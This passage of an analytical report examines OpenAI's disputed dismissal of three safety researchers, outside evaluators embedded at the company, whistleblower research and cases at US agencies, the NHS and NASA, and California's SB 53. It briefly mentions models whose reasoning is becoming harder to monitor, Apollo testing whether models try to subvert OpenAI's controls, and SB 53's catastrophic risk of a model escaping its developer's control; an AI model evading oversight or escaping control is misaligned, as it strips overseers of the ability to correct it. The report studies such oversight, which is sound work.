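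The public disagreement is mostly about authorisation. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and his colleagues describe rules that were still changing. The company's case would be fairly strong if it has an email telling Korbak not to send METR a particular document and he sent it anyway, but much weaker if his managers knew what he was sending and said nothing until September. Neither side has published anything that would settle this.

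On 1 September the news site The Information had reported security concerns about a technique behind Astra. The three deny rumours that they leaked the story and say it harmed their own efforts to limit unmonitorable models. They also mention allegations inside the company about a shared board-level memo, and say OpenAI never raised the subject with them, so they had no chance to respond.

It is also unclear whether the case has much to do with objecting to a release. Korbak had worked on why the reasoning of models like Astra was becoming harder to monitor, and a company might prefer not to have such evidence before a launch. But in the letter the three don't describe opposing a particular release, and asking OpenAI to stop making models harder to monitor is just one of their parting recommendations. Balesni wrote separately that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term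 corporate interests. Even if Balesni is right, the company might have been punishing them for contact with outsiders rather than for anything they said in a meeting about a launch.

OpenAI also doesn't seem to dismiss everyone with cautious views. Wang coined the term "pacing", which became known through *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition that 394 OpenAI employees signed. Removing everyone who favoured slower progress would have meant dismissing many people. But OpenAI could still have dismissed a few to deter the others, much as Labour suspended only a few of its welfare rebels.

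### Whether colleagues became afraid to speak

The letter's most important claim for anyone considering a penalty is that messages about the dismissals, inside and outside OpenAI, had made the staff who stayed "afraid to speak". Korbak and his colleagues argued that nobody could know what was allowed if conduct that was normal in September could end a career in October. Wang said more bluntly on social media that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

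The three could talk to recent colleagues, so they may well have known how people felt. But they had also just lost their jobs and wanted to show that the company had treated them badly. No survey of OpenAI's staff or count of objections before and after the dismissals is public. A count might not help much, since fewer objections could mean that people were frightened or that the models had improved.

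They described the company before October in surprisingly favourable terms, writing that staff could "raise safety concerns and disagree openly" and that OpenAI encouraged them to draw on independent experts. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company had long punished objections routinely, although Wang also said that the three were not the first to leave OpenAI in suspicious circumstances.

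Even if OpenAI's account is entirely true, the dismissals could still discourage people from objecting. Colleagues who don't know which act led to the dismissals have to guess, and some will avoid anything that might have been the cause. A researcher might stop sending unpolished results to METR, or wait for written permission before mentioning a worrying test. A vague explanation may deter more good-faith behaviour than a clear rule would. OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons for being vague, such as protecting the privacy of the people involved or confidential material. But it could have reduced the guesswork by publishing what staff may share with evaluators, which is roughly what the letter asked for.

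### OpenAI's embedded assessors

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with METR and three other outside organisations: Goodfire, Transluce and Apollo Research, where Balesni had been a founding member. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert OpenAI's controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

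The access is narrower than Altman promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

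The rules on conversations bear most directly on objections. Apollo can speak freely to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI says assessors may ask to speak to other employees.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and gives OpenAI credit for voluntarily choosing credible partners. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

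This arrangement makes it clearer whom staff may talk to, so it partly answers the complaint about unclear rules. Someone in Korbak's position could now point to a list of approved contacts. But the arrangement doesn't give an ordinary tester a confidential route to an outsider. If a tester outside the approved group thinks her managers have played down a result and contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before she can explain the problem properly. She may decide it is safer not to contact Apollo at all. OpenAI has good reason to control access to its most valuable secrets, and outside assessors could misunderstand a stray remark, but the arrangement protects the company against these risks better than it protects the tester against her managers.

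### Other disputed removals

OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, in April 2024 closely resembles the later case. The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, and that it was unclear what they had leaked. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* linked the dismissals to an internal power struggle. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman five months earlier.

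Aschenbrenner gave his side that June, and Mowshowitz went through it in detail in *OpenAI #8*. The alleged leak was a brainstorming document that Aschenbrenner had shared with outside researchers about six months before. He said sharing such documents for feedback was normal at the company. He had also sent members of the board a memo he wrote, warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets.

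Aschenbrenner says the company told him that the security memo was why it fired him rather than giving him a warning. *OpenAI #8* treats this, if true, as a sign of retaliation, and notes that nobody had denied it. An OpenAI spokeswoman denied it the next month, telling the New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, he committed a real but minor breach, and he was dismissed rather than warned because of his memo. The memo was about security, so even on his own account he wasn't strictly penalized for objecting to a release. But it went to the board, which is supposed to supervise management, and punishing an employee for that would make the board much less useful as a check.

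In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who led the team that wrote the rules for how people could use its products. She had opposed the company's plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* that the dismissal followed a leave of absence, and that OpenAI's stated reason was sex discrimination against a male employee. Beiermeister said the allegation was false. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

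Her opposition to the plan is closer to an objection to a release than anything known about the other dismissals. But the stated reason for her dismissal has nothing to do with safety, and the evidence for or against it would normally stay in a confidential personnel file. The fact that she objected first doesn't show that she was dismissed for objecting. An executive who raised a concern in good faith could also have mistreated a colleague.

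Devin Kim's dispute with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has gone further by reaching the courts. xAI dismissed Kim in September 2025, and Kim sued in June 2026, alleging retaliation. A complaint contains only one side's allegations, but litigation can force a company to hand over internal messages that journalists would not otherwise see. Many such cases settle before a court decides what happened, so the lawsuit may never produce a public answer. Whether Kim has a claim depends on the legal tests for retaliation, which differ from the word's ordinary meaning.

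Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is a useful comparison with the disputed removals. He gave his own reasons in public, so there is no company explanation for outsiders to doubt. His departure isn't evidence that Anthropic punishes objections, or that it tolerates them, since people may leave because they expect to be ignored or punished. Either way, Anthropic now had a critic outside the company with a very large audience instead of one inside it. A manager who removes a critic to avoid embarrassment might get the same result.

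| Person and company | Type of removal | Company's stated ground | The person's account | What is established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak, OpenAI, 2026 | Dismissal | Mishandled sensitive information | Was doing his job by talking to METR | He was the technical contact for METR |
| Balesni, OpenAI, 2026 | Dismissal | Mishandled sensitive information | Shared only cleaned-up material, with senior support | OpenAI has published no details of a breach |
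| Wang, OpenAI, 2026 | Dismissal | Mishandled sensitive information | Opened an email by accident and reported it | She says herself that she opened the email |
| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | Dismissal | Leaked information | A security memo turned a warning into a dismissal | He shared a document with outsiders; its sensitivity is disputed |
| Mądry, OpenAI, 2024 | Reassignment | New research project | No public complaint | He stopped leading Preparedness |
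| Beiermeister, OpenAI, 2026 | Dismissal | Sex discrimination | The allegation is false | She had opposed "adult mode" |
| Kim, xAI, 2025 | Dismissal | For the court to examine | Retaliation | Kim has sued |
| Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | None; he resigned | None | The companies are gambling with people's lives | He left and criticised both companies in public |

There is no proof in any of these cases that a company announced a formal penalty for objecting and then removed a staff member for opposing a release. The cases therefore can't show whether such a penalty would deter opportunists or improve decisions. They are better evidence of what happens without clear rules, when a company removes people who have raised concerns and everyone else has to infer why.

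### Why outsiders cannot easily tell misconduct from pretext

Safety researchers handle confidential material every day, often under rules written in a hurry, and many of them probably break one eventually. A company that wanted to remove a critic might only have to look for a real breach, which would be a more effective pretext than an invented one. Proving that the breach happened would then do little to show why the company acted on it.

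In an invented example, a company has 200 employees, 20 of whom often criticise its releases. Sixty employees, including six of the critics, have broken a rule about sharing documents. If the company picks three rule-breakers at random and dismisses them, the chance that all three are critics is about one in 1,700. Anyone who knew these figures would have good reason to suspect that the choice wasn't random.

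But critics may have jobs that involve more contact with outsiders. If all 20 critics had broken the rule, along with 40 other employees, the chance would be about one in 30. That is still suspicious, but much less so, and the chance would be higher still if the critics' breaches were more serious. All three people broke the rule in both versions, so an outsider would also need to know how many others broke it and kept their jobs, which only the company knows.

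Both sides also have reasons to keep quiet. A company may owe its former employees privacy, and its lawyers will usually advise it to say as little as possible. Describing a leak in detail could also reveal the secret. Former employees are often still bound by confidentiality agreements, so someone who sent a harmless document to an evaluator may be unable to show it to anyone else. The public therefore tends to hear a short corporate statement and a long personal one, and the longer account may seem more convincing simply because it is more detailed.

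Managers at the same company can also have different motives. A security officer may sincerely want to punish a breach, while an executive who has been tired of the researcher's memos for months is happy to approve the dismissal. Korbak says it was the head of safety who told him the company had lost trust in him. This fits poorly with the idea that commercial managers simply get rid of safety staff, although a head of safety also works for the chief executive.

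When Labour suspended four MPs in July 2025, voters could compare them with the 45 other rebels who kept the whip. There is no equivalent record of who in an AI company objected to a release, who shared a document and what happened to each of them. An independent body with access to personnel files could make the comparison. Without one, even a company that dismissed a researcher for genuine misconduct would find it hard to prove that this was the reason, including to its own staff.

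## Evidence from other workplaces that punished or protected dissent

Employees in other workplaces report more problems when speaking up is less risky, and at least some of the extra reports are well founded. The best evidence against protecting dissent comes from a laboratory experiment in which protection also produced so many false reports that investigators began to ignore them. Some US agencies and British hospitals have removed staff who dissented. The evidence of how this affected the dissenters is much better than the evidence of whether the organisations then made worse decisions.

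### When losing a job costs less

American workers who lose their jobs can often claim weekly unemployment insurance payments for a limited time. *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing* (Heese and Perez-Cavazos, 2021) used large increases in these payments to test whether fear of dismissal keeps employees quiet. Higher payments make dismissal easier to bear without making it less likely, so if fear was holding people back, complaints should have risen with the payments.

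When unemployment insurance was more generous, employees made more complaints about workplace safety to the regulator, which also found more violations and imposed more penalties. The effects appeared mainly in firms with weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where retaliation is more likely. *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, another version of the paper, estimates that a law completely protecting whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. This is an extrapolation, because unemployment insurance replaces only part of a salary.

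The increase in violations found is probably the most important result. If the new complaints had come mostly from people with a grudge, the regulator would have received more complaints without finding many more violations. The researchers also ruled out that higher payments had caused more misconduct. But the average complaint could still have become weaker. For example, if 100 complaints used to lead to 40 violations and 137 now lead to 48, the regulator finds more violations even though a smaller share of complaints leads to one.

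A penalty for objecting would have the opposite effect, because staff would risk more by speaking up. The study gives good reason to expect fewer well-founded objections, but not to predict how many fewer. AI researchers may have shares worth far more than any unemployment payment, and they may find another job within weeks. The workers in the study were reporting existing hazards to an outside regulator, whereas a safety tester usually warns managers about harm that might happen later, which is harder to check.

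### Hiding real complaints among random ones

A company can also make complaints safer by making it impossible to tell who complained. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested a way to do this at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Their method takes the idea behind the random retests in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model of intimidation and applies it to survey answers.

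The method is called hard garbling, and works as follows:

1. An interviewer phones a worker and asks a sensitive question, such as whether her supervisor has threatened her.
2. If she answers yes, the computer records a yes.
3. If she answers no, the computer usually records a no, but it changes a fixed share of these answers to yes at random.
4. The researchers know how large that share is, so they can work out how many of the recorded complaints are artificial.

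Suppose 60 out of 1,000 workers answer yes, and the computer changes 20% of the other 940 answers to yes. It then records 248 yes answers, of which 188 are artificial. If *r* is the share of workers who really answered yes, the recorded share is *r* + 0.2(1 − *r*). From the recorded share of 24.8%, the researchers can calculate that *r* is (0.248 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8, or 6%, the correct share.

A supervisor who got hold of the records would learn very little about any one worker. In this example, there is only a 24% chance that a worker with a recorded complaint actually made one (60 ÷ 248), and she can always say the computer added it. The computer never changes a yes to a no, so no real complaint disappears. Older versions of the idea, dating back to the 1960s, asked people to randomise their own answers with something like a spinner, whereas hard garbling has the computer do it.

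The company's senior managers wanted to know how common harassment was, the researchers wrote on VoxDev, a development economics website. J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh* explains that the researchers surveyed 2,245 workers, randomly divided into nine groups that received different combinations of techniques. Boudreau and colleagues found that with hard garbling, reports of physical harassment rose by 290%, sexual harassment by 271%, and threatening behaviour by 45%.

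| | Reported when asked directly | Approximate rate with hard garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 5.9% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 6.7% |
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 14.4% |

Two other techniques were much less successful. Interviewers tried to build rapport with some workers before asking the questions, which had no significant effect overall. Leaving out information about which team some workers belonged to didn't significantly increase reporting either. Workers may have doubted that this would protect them, since the interviewer had evidently phoned them. Staff at an AI company might have the same doubts about a confidential survey.

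Nobody checked whether the extra complaints were true. Most of them probably were, since workers had little to gain by inventing harassment in a survey that couldn't identify them. But the same protection also made it safe to exaggerate. The study is therefore strong evidence that people had been keeping quiet, and weaker evidence about how much harassment there was. It didn't test whether managers made better decisions with the new figures.

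The results also suggest that victims were often isolated in their teams. A company that waited for a second complaint before acting would have missed many of them.

Hard garbling would be less useful in a small safety team. If 20 testers were asked whether to delay a release, and the computer had a 20% chance of changing each "no" to "yes", it would create about four artificial objections on average, and often as few as two or as many as six. Management couldn't tell whether one tester had objected or none had. A recorded "yes" also wouldn't show which safeguard had failed. The method would work better for asking several hundred employees whether a manager had ever pressed them to drop a concern. Their answers could show that the company had a problem with intimidation, which it could then investigate in other ways.

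### When protection attracts false reports

*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment in Hamburg that provides the best support for managers who worry about opportunists. The 648 participants, nearly all of them students, each played one of six versions of a game about misconduct at work. The main comparison involved 240 of them.

In each of 30 rounds, the computer put people into groups of four: an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander. The employer could gain 50 points through misconduct that hurt the bystander. The employee saw what the employer had done and could send a true or false report. The prosecutor saw only the report and decided whether to investigate. An investigation always revealed the truth, and a guilty employer paid a fine of 60. The employer could then dismiss the employee, who would lose a wage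 of 40 for that round.

Some employees were very productive, while others were less productive than the replacement the employer could hire, which gave employers a financial reason to dismiss them. In one version of the game employers could dismiss anybody, but in the other they couldn't dismiss an employee who had sent a report, even a false one.

| | No protection | Protection for any report |
|---|---|---|
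| Less productive employees who reported real misconduct | 76% | 97% |
| More productive employees who reported real misconduct | 64% | 89% |
| Less productive employees who made a report when there was no misconduct | 23% | 81% |
| More productive employees who made a report when there was no misconduct | 14% | 38% |
| Reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
| Reports that the prosecutor investigated | 93% | 65% |
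| Misconduct that nobody detected | 29% | 38% |

Protection made employees more willing to report misconduct. Retaliation was a real danger without it, since unrestricted employers dismissed 30% of the productive employees who sent a report and only 1% of those who did not, even though this meant losing a good worker.

But false reports increased even more. Less productive employees often sent them to save their jobs, like the careless tester in the earlier example who objects to a launch to avoid discipline. Prosecutors investigated fewer reports, and slightly more misconduct went undetected. Employers didn't behave any better when employees were protected.

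The prosecutors had a good financial reason to be more sceptical. When there was misconduct, they lost 10 points by investigating and 20 by not investigating. When there was none, they lost 20 by investigating and none by not investigating. Investigating was therefore worthwhile only if the chance of misconduct was above two thirds. Without protection, 71% of reports were true, just above this threshold. With protection, 58% were, so a prosecutor who cared only about points should have ignored the reports.

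This supports the signalling argument, because reports were more believable when people could lose their jobs for making them. But the result depended heavily on the prosecutor's payoffs. The bystander lost 70 points from undetected misconduct and 50 from detected misconduct, but neither loss affected the prosecutor's score. A prosecutor who also counted the 20 points that detection saved the bystander would have investigated whenever the chance of misconduct was above 40%, and would have acted on reports in both versions. The same applies to a chief executive who counts harm outside the company.

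In another version of the game, employees gained protection only if an investigation confirmed their report. Less productive employees still reported 92% of real misconduct and more productive employees 80%, but their rates of false reporting fell to 19% and 5%. As a result, 76% of reports were true, a higher share than without any protection. Even so, prosecutors investigated only 79% of all reports. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may underestimate how informative a report is when they know the sender has protection. Managers could make the same mistake about a protected safety team.

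Protecting only the objectors who turn out to be right would work less well at an AI company than it did in the laboratory. Employees in the experiment always knew whether there had been misconduct, so a false report was always a lie. A safety tester rarely knows whether a model will cause harm. If she thinks there is a 30% chance of a disaster, she should certainly tell management, but a rule that protected her only if she was right would leave her unprotected 70% of the time. Much safety work consists of investigating worries that turn out to be unfounded.

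The researchers note that false reports were probably more common in the game than they would be at work, where lying can damage a person's reputation and job prospects. When they removed employers' financial reason to dismiss weaker employees, false reports fell to about 5% in the game without protection. Protection still raised them to about half of the cases without misconduct, and prosecutors again became less responsive. But this time protection deterred some employers, with misconduct falling from 50% to 32% among those with less productive employees. The effect of protection depended partly on why employers wanted to dismiss people.

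### The EPA's Declaration of Dissent

On 30 June 2025, staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a letter called the "Declaration of Dissent". They accused the agency's leaders of politicising science and giving up on protecting public health. They objected, for example, to research cuts and to plans to rescind drinking water standards for some long-lasting chemicals. On 3 July the agency put about 140 of them on leave while it investigated.

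The EPA's treatment of these employees is probably the closest real case to a company suspending staff for dissent. But they had criticised their leaders' policies in public, which is quite different from an AI researcher telling a release committee that a safeguard doesn't work. Their letter is more like an open petition, such as the one 394 OpenAI employees signed about slowing down AI development.

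Lee Zeldin, the head of the EPA, announced a "zero tolerance policy" towards officials who undermined the administration's agenda. His own staff had advised against punishing dissenters. The director of the ethics office wrote on 1 July that the employees were "simply exercising their first amendment rights" (Bogardus, 2026, *Zeldin disciplined EPA dissenters after ethics office found no ‘concern’*). The next day an EPA lawyer advised the agency to avoid anything that might look retaliatory or have "a chilling effect" on other staff. That advice reached several political appointees before the agency disciplined the employees (Bogardus, 2026, *Trump EPA punished dissenters despite ‘legal risk‘ warning*). The agency says this was only preliminary advice from a member of staff.

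While the employees were on leave, the EPA searched their work computers and email accounts. It also ordered them to say in a survey whether they had used government resources to read or sign the letter. It eventually charged signers with "conduct unbecoming of a federal employee", which included conduct that could damage morale or "foster disharmony". One employee told Bogardus that the charge was "vague enough to mean almost anything". An AI company that banned "obstructive" objections would have a similar problem, since almost any objection to a launch causes some disharmony.

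Accounts of the final punishments differ. The agency's largest union estimated that the EPA had removed nine employees and six more who were still on probation, and had suspended over 50 for two weeks without pay. In June 2026, 22 senators put the number of dismissals at 20 in a letter to Zeldin (Office of Senator Murray, 2026). They also said the agency had suspended everyone else it had put on leave, but others report that some received only a written reprimand.

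Two of the people dismissed were biologists at a laboratory in Duluth, Minnesota. According to their lawsuit, the EPA's own investigation found that they hadn't used work resources to sign the letter and that signing it hadn't interfered with their jobs. The manager of one of them, Stephanie Eytcheson, had recently called the agency "extremely lucky" to have her. Kaeding reports for Wisconsin Public Radio that the agency dismissed both on 29 August, a day after its lawyer repeated his advice.

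Both biologists were on probation, so they couldn't appeal to the board that hears most federal employees' cases. Their lawyers argue that this is why the agency picked them. According to PEER, which represents some of the dismissed staff, a dismissal notice gives a different reason for some of the other removals, referring to public-facing jobs that required "alignment with the agency's communication strategies". Labour MPs also suspected their party of choosing vulnerable targets in 2025, when it suspended four rebels who seemed to have few allies. If an organisation can choose whom to punish, it may well choose the people least able to fight back rather than those whose conduct was worst.

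Six of the dismissed employees appealed to the board in December 2025. Seven others sued on 30 June 2026 in federal courts in Washington and Illinois, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Seven Former EPA Workers File Lawsuits Alleging Unjust Firings*. Borst (2026) reports in *Democrats accuse Zeldin of misleading them over fired dissenters* that in July senior House Democrats accused Zeldin of misleading them when he testified that he had acted on the advice of counsel. In September the union sued the EPA for ending its contract, alleging that the agency did so partly to make it easier to discipline the people who signed the letter, according to Wagner (2026) in *EPA union sues management over contract termination*. None of these cases appears to have led to a ruling on whether the punishments were lawful.

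The union also estimated that the leave, suspensions and dismissals had wasted 47,000 hours of work and $2 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA Suspends Dozens of Employees Who Signed Letter of Dissent*. The union has an interest in a high figure, but the hours come to about eight working weeks for each of the 140 people, which is consistent with the roughly two months they spent on leave. An AI company that suspended several testers during an investigation would also lose their work, possibly just before a launch.

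### FEMA and the other agencies

Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which responds to disasters in the United States, published their own letter, the Katrina Declaration, on 25 August 2025. They warned that cuts to the agency risked another catastrophe like Hurricane Katrina. The next day the Department of Homeland Security, which runs FEMA, put the employees who had signed by name on indefinite leave, according to Lawyers for Good Government's *FEMA Whistleblowers Reinstated* (2025).

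These employees filed whistleblower complaints and returned to work in December 2025, but Common Dreams reports that 14 of them were soon back on leave. In late April 2026, eight months after first sending them home, FEMA told them in a memo that it had closed its investigation and that they could return to full duty. It also told them to send any media requests to FEMA's leadership, according to Bloomberg Government's *FEMA Reinstates Staff Who Criticized Trump Cuts to Agency* (2026). One of the 14, Abby McIlraith, told a reporter that she felt "pretty vindicated", in a story carried by The Business Journal (2026).

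By then the department had a new secretary, Markwayne Mullin. A senator had asked him to reinstate the staff at his confirmation hearing in March, according to *Senator Kim Successfully Advocates for FEMA ‘Katrina Declaration’ Whistleblowers to be Reinstated* (Office of Senator Andy Kim, 2026). It isn't clear whether the request, the complaints or the change of leadership led to the reinstatements. None of them publicly established that the suspensions had been wrong.

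Other agencies took little action against staff who signed similar letters. PEER's *EPA Alone Pursues Discipline Against Federal Workers Who Signed Dissent Letter* (2026) found that NASA and the National Science Foundation disciplined nobody. The National Institutes of Health put one employee on paid leave for about six months and then reinstated them. PEER is representing people in the EPA dispute, but the large differences it describes suggest that punishment depended more on who ran the agency than on what employees had done.

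In principle, researchers could use these differences to compare how willing staff were to speak up afterwards at agencies that punished signers and at those that didn't, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The most direct sign of fear is that signers' names disappeared. Eos, a science news magazine, reports that more than 300 EPA staff signed the EPA letter and that 170 of them originally gave their names. By the afternoon of 3 July, every signatory on the public list was anonymous.

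FEMA's staff wrote their letter eight weeks after the EPA suspensions, and a much smaller share signed by name. Funk reports in *FEMA Reinstates Workers Who Signed a Letter Criticizing Agency Leadership* that 35 of the 191 current and former employees who signed, or 18%, did so publicly, compared with more than half of the EPA staff who signed. The EPA suspensions may well have frightened people at FEMA, though the two workforces could have differed anyway.

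More than 150 people at FEMA still signed anonymously. Fear seems to have changed how they dissented without stopping them. This would be a poor result for an AI company, because managers can't ask an anonymous signatory to repeat an experiment or explain an odd result.

None of this shows that the suspensions led the EPA or FEMA to make worse decisions. Political appointees had already chosen the policies that the letters criticised, and they probably would have kept those policies even if they hadn't suspended the signers. To show an effect on decisions, we would need to know which warnings employees later withheld and what leaders would have done with them.

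### Excluding doctors in the NHS

In Britain's National Health Service (NHS), employers can suspend a doctor from work while they investigate an allegation, which is called exclusion. Exclusion is supposed to be neutral and to protect patients and evidence. But even on full pay, an excluded doctor can lose skills, reputation and contact with colleagues, so exclusion can be a severe punishment before anyone has proved the allegation.

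In one of the best-known cases, Raj Mattu, a cardiologist in Coventry, spoke publicly in 2001 about the danger of squeezing a fifth bed into hospital bays designed for four. His employer suspended him in 2002 over an allegation of bullying, kept him away from work for about five years, and dismissed him in 2010. An employment tribunal ruled in 2014 that the dismissal was unfair and that he had suffered for whistleblowing. Until that ruling, twelve years after his suspension, people outside the hospital had to decide whether to believe Mattu or his employer. He later received more than £1 million in compensation.

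Robert Francis, a barrister who had led the inquiry into poor care at Stafford Hospital, reviewed the treatment of NHS whistleblowers in *Freedom to Speak Up* (2015). More than 600 people wrote to him and over 19,000 answered surveys. About 30% of the staff who had raised a concern said they felt unsafe afterwards. Among those who had never raised one, about 18% gave distrust of the system as a reason and about 15% gave fear of victimisation.

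These figures support the claim that fear keeps some people quiet, but many staff presumably had nothing to report. The people who wrote to Francis were also much more likely than average to have had a bad experience. He recommended that every NHS trust appoint someone whom staff could approach with concerns, and the NHS now has a large network of these "guardians", though they can't make managers act. In the NHS's 2024 staff survey, only about 62% felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them, and about half were confident that their organisation would address their concern.

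Hospitals offer somewhat better evidence than the EPA that ignoring staff can lead to bad decisions, because patients sometimes suffer from the problem that staff reported. Francis found that managers at Stafford had failed to listen to staff and patients while standards of care were appalling. But it is hard to separate the effect of punishing staff from the effect of ignoring them, because a hospital that never excluded anyone from work could still leave complaints unread.

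### Formal dissent at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, gives employees a formal way to disagree. They can discuss a problem informally, or refuse to approve a draft document and have managers respond in writing. If they still think the agency is wrong about something important, they can file a *differing professional opinion*.

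A senior manager then appoints a small panel to examine the opinion, and the employee can suggest one of its members. The panel reports to the manager, who decides and explains the decision in writing. The employee can appeal to a more senior official. The agency forbids retaliation, and can publish the case file if the employee wants it to.

This process would give an AI tester several things that OpenAI's 2025 framework doesn't, including reviewers from outside her management chain, written reasons and an appeal. It also limits how long a dispute can last, so the NRC can deal with a persistent objector without removing anyone.

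Employees file only a few of these opinions in a typical year, and they often lose. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that new information about nearby earthquake faults meant the plant no longer met the terms of its licence. A panel disagreed, and the agency rejected his appeal in 2014. His loss doesn't mean the process failed, because he got a detailed answer and the public could eventually compare his reasoning with the agency's.

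A low number of formal opinions may mean that staff settle most disagreements informally, or that they think filing one will harm their careers. The NRC has studied fear of reprisal among people who raise differing views, and some of them believed they had suffered for doing so. A formal procedure evidently doesn't remove every reason to go public. In 2016, seven of the agency's engineers petitioned the NRC as private citizens to make nuclear plants correct an electrical weakness.

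### NASA, Columbia and Starliner

Under NASA's rules, employees who take part in a technical decision can agree, disagree but fully support the decision, or formally dissent. Someone who dissents works with the other side to write down the facts they agree on, their different conclusions and their reasons. They take this to the next level of management, and the dispute can go up to the head of the agency if necessary. Amazon's "disagree and commit" is similar to the second option, but NASA also lets people decline to commit when they think the matter is too important.

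NASA strengthened these rules after losing the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. A piece of foam had hit the shuttle's wing during launch. Engineers wanted images of the damage while the crew was still in orbit, but managers didn't pursue them. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email warning of a grave hazard but never sent it to managers. He later explained that he hadn't wanted to bypass his superiors. The wing failed during re-entry and all seven astronauts died.

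The accident investigators concluded that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but possible if managers had understood the damage early enough. This is unusually good evidence that failing to press a warning can contribute to a disastrous decision. But nobody had suspended Rocha or threatened to. Other engineers had also asked for images, so managers had some warning and discounted it. A penalty for objecting would probably have made things worse, but the outcome might still have been the same without any penalties.

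In 2024, thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing thought the capsule could bring them home safely, but some NASA engineers doubted it, and in August the agency decided to return it empty. Starliner landed safely in September, and the astronauts came back in a SpaceX capsule the following March. The safe landing doesn't prove that the doubters were wrong, since the risk could still have been too high.

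NASA's report on its investigation into the flight, published in February 2026, severely criticised leadership and decision-making as well as the hardware. Interviewees described shouting in meetings. Some had stopped speaking up because they expected others to dismiss what they said, even though NASA had a formal route for dissent throughout and the more cautious engineers had won the most important argument.

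## When the law treats suspension or reassignment as retaliation

Moving a safety researcher to another job because she objected to a release can be illegal, even if she keeps her full salary. It depends mainly on what she objected to. California, the European Union and the United Kingdom protect employees fairly well when they report that their company is breaking the law, but less consistently when they object that a legal release is too dangerous.

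Suppose a tester works in San Francisco for a large AI developer and finds that the safeguard meant to stop its model from helping people make pathogens fails one time in ten. A week before the launch, she writes to her manager that the company should wait. The company launches on time and moves her to a product team at the same pay.

### Which objections California protects

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general whistleblowing law, covers employees in every industry. SB 53, a law on advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026, added protections for some employees of "frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

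The tester is probably a "covered employee", which SB 53 defines as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that this could include anyone who works on information security, or only the safety staff who handle catastrophic risks. The definition excludes contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models.

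Her memo went to a manager, which SB 53 allows. She must also have reasonable cause to believe that it reveals a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's transparency rules. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

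- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

The memo probably qualifies if her tests show that the model could give expert help with a deadly pathogen. It might not if she wrote only that the safeguard made her uneasy. If she had found that the model was very good at helping criminals break into hospital computers, this part of the law wouldn't protect her, because people would be directing the attacks. LawAI points out that the size of the attack doesn't change this.

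She has another route if the launch broke the law. SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the company skipped a test it had promised in its framework, it violated state law, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports that to a manager. If the company followed its framework, she has to rely on the narrower rule about catastrophic risks.

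State of California's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024) protects reports of illegality "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties". If a tester's report of a failed test discloses illegality, her employer therefore can't defeat her claim by arguing that she was just doing her job. SB 53's rule on catastrophic risks lacks those words, but courts would probably read it the same way. It covers only people whose job is to deal with such risks, so excluding reports made as part of the job would leave it with very little to protect.

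In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that section 1102.5 also protects an employee who reports a violation to someone, such as a manager, who already knows about it.

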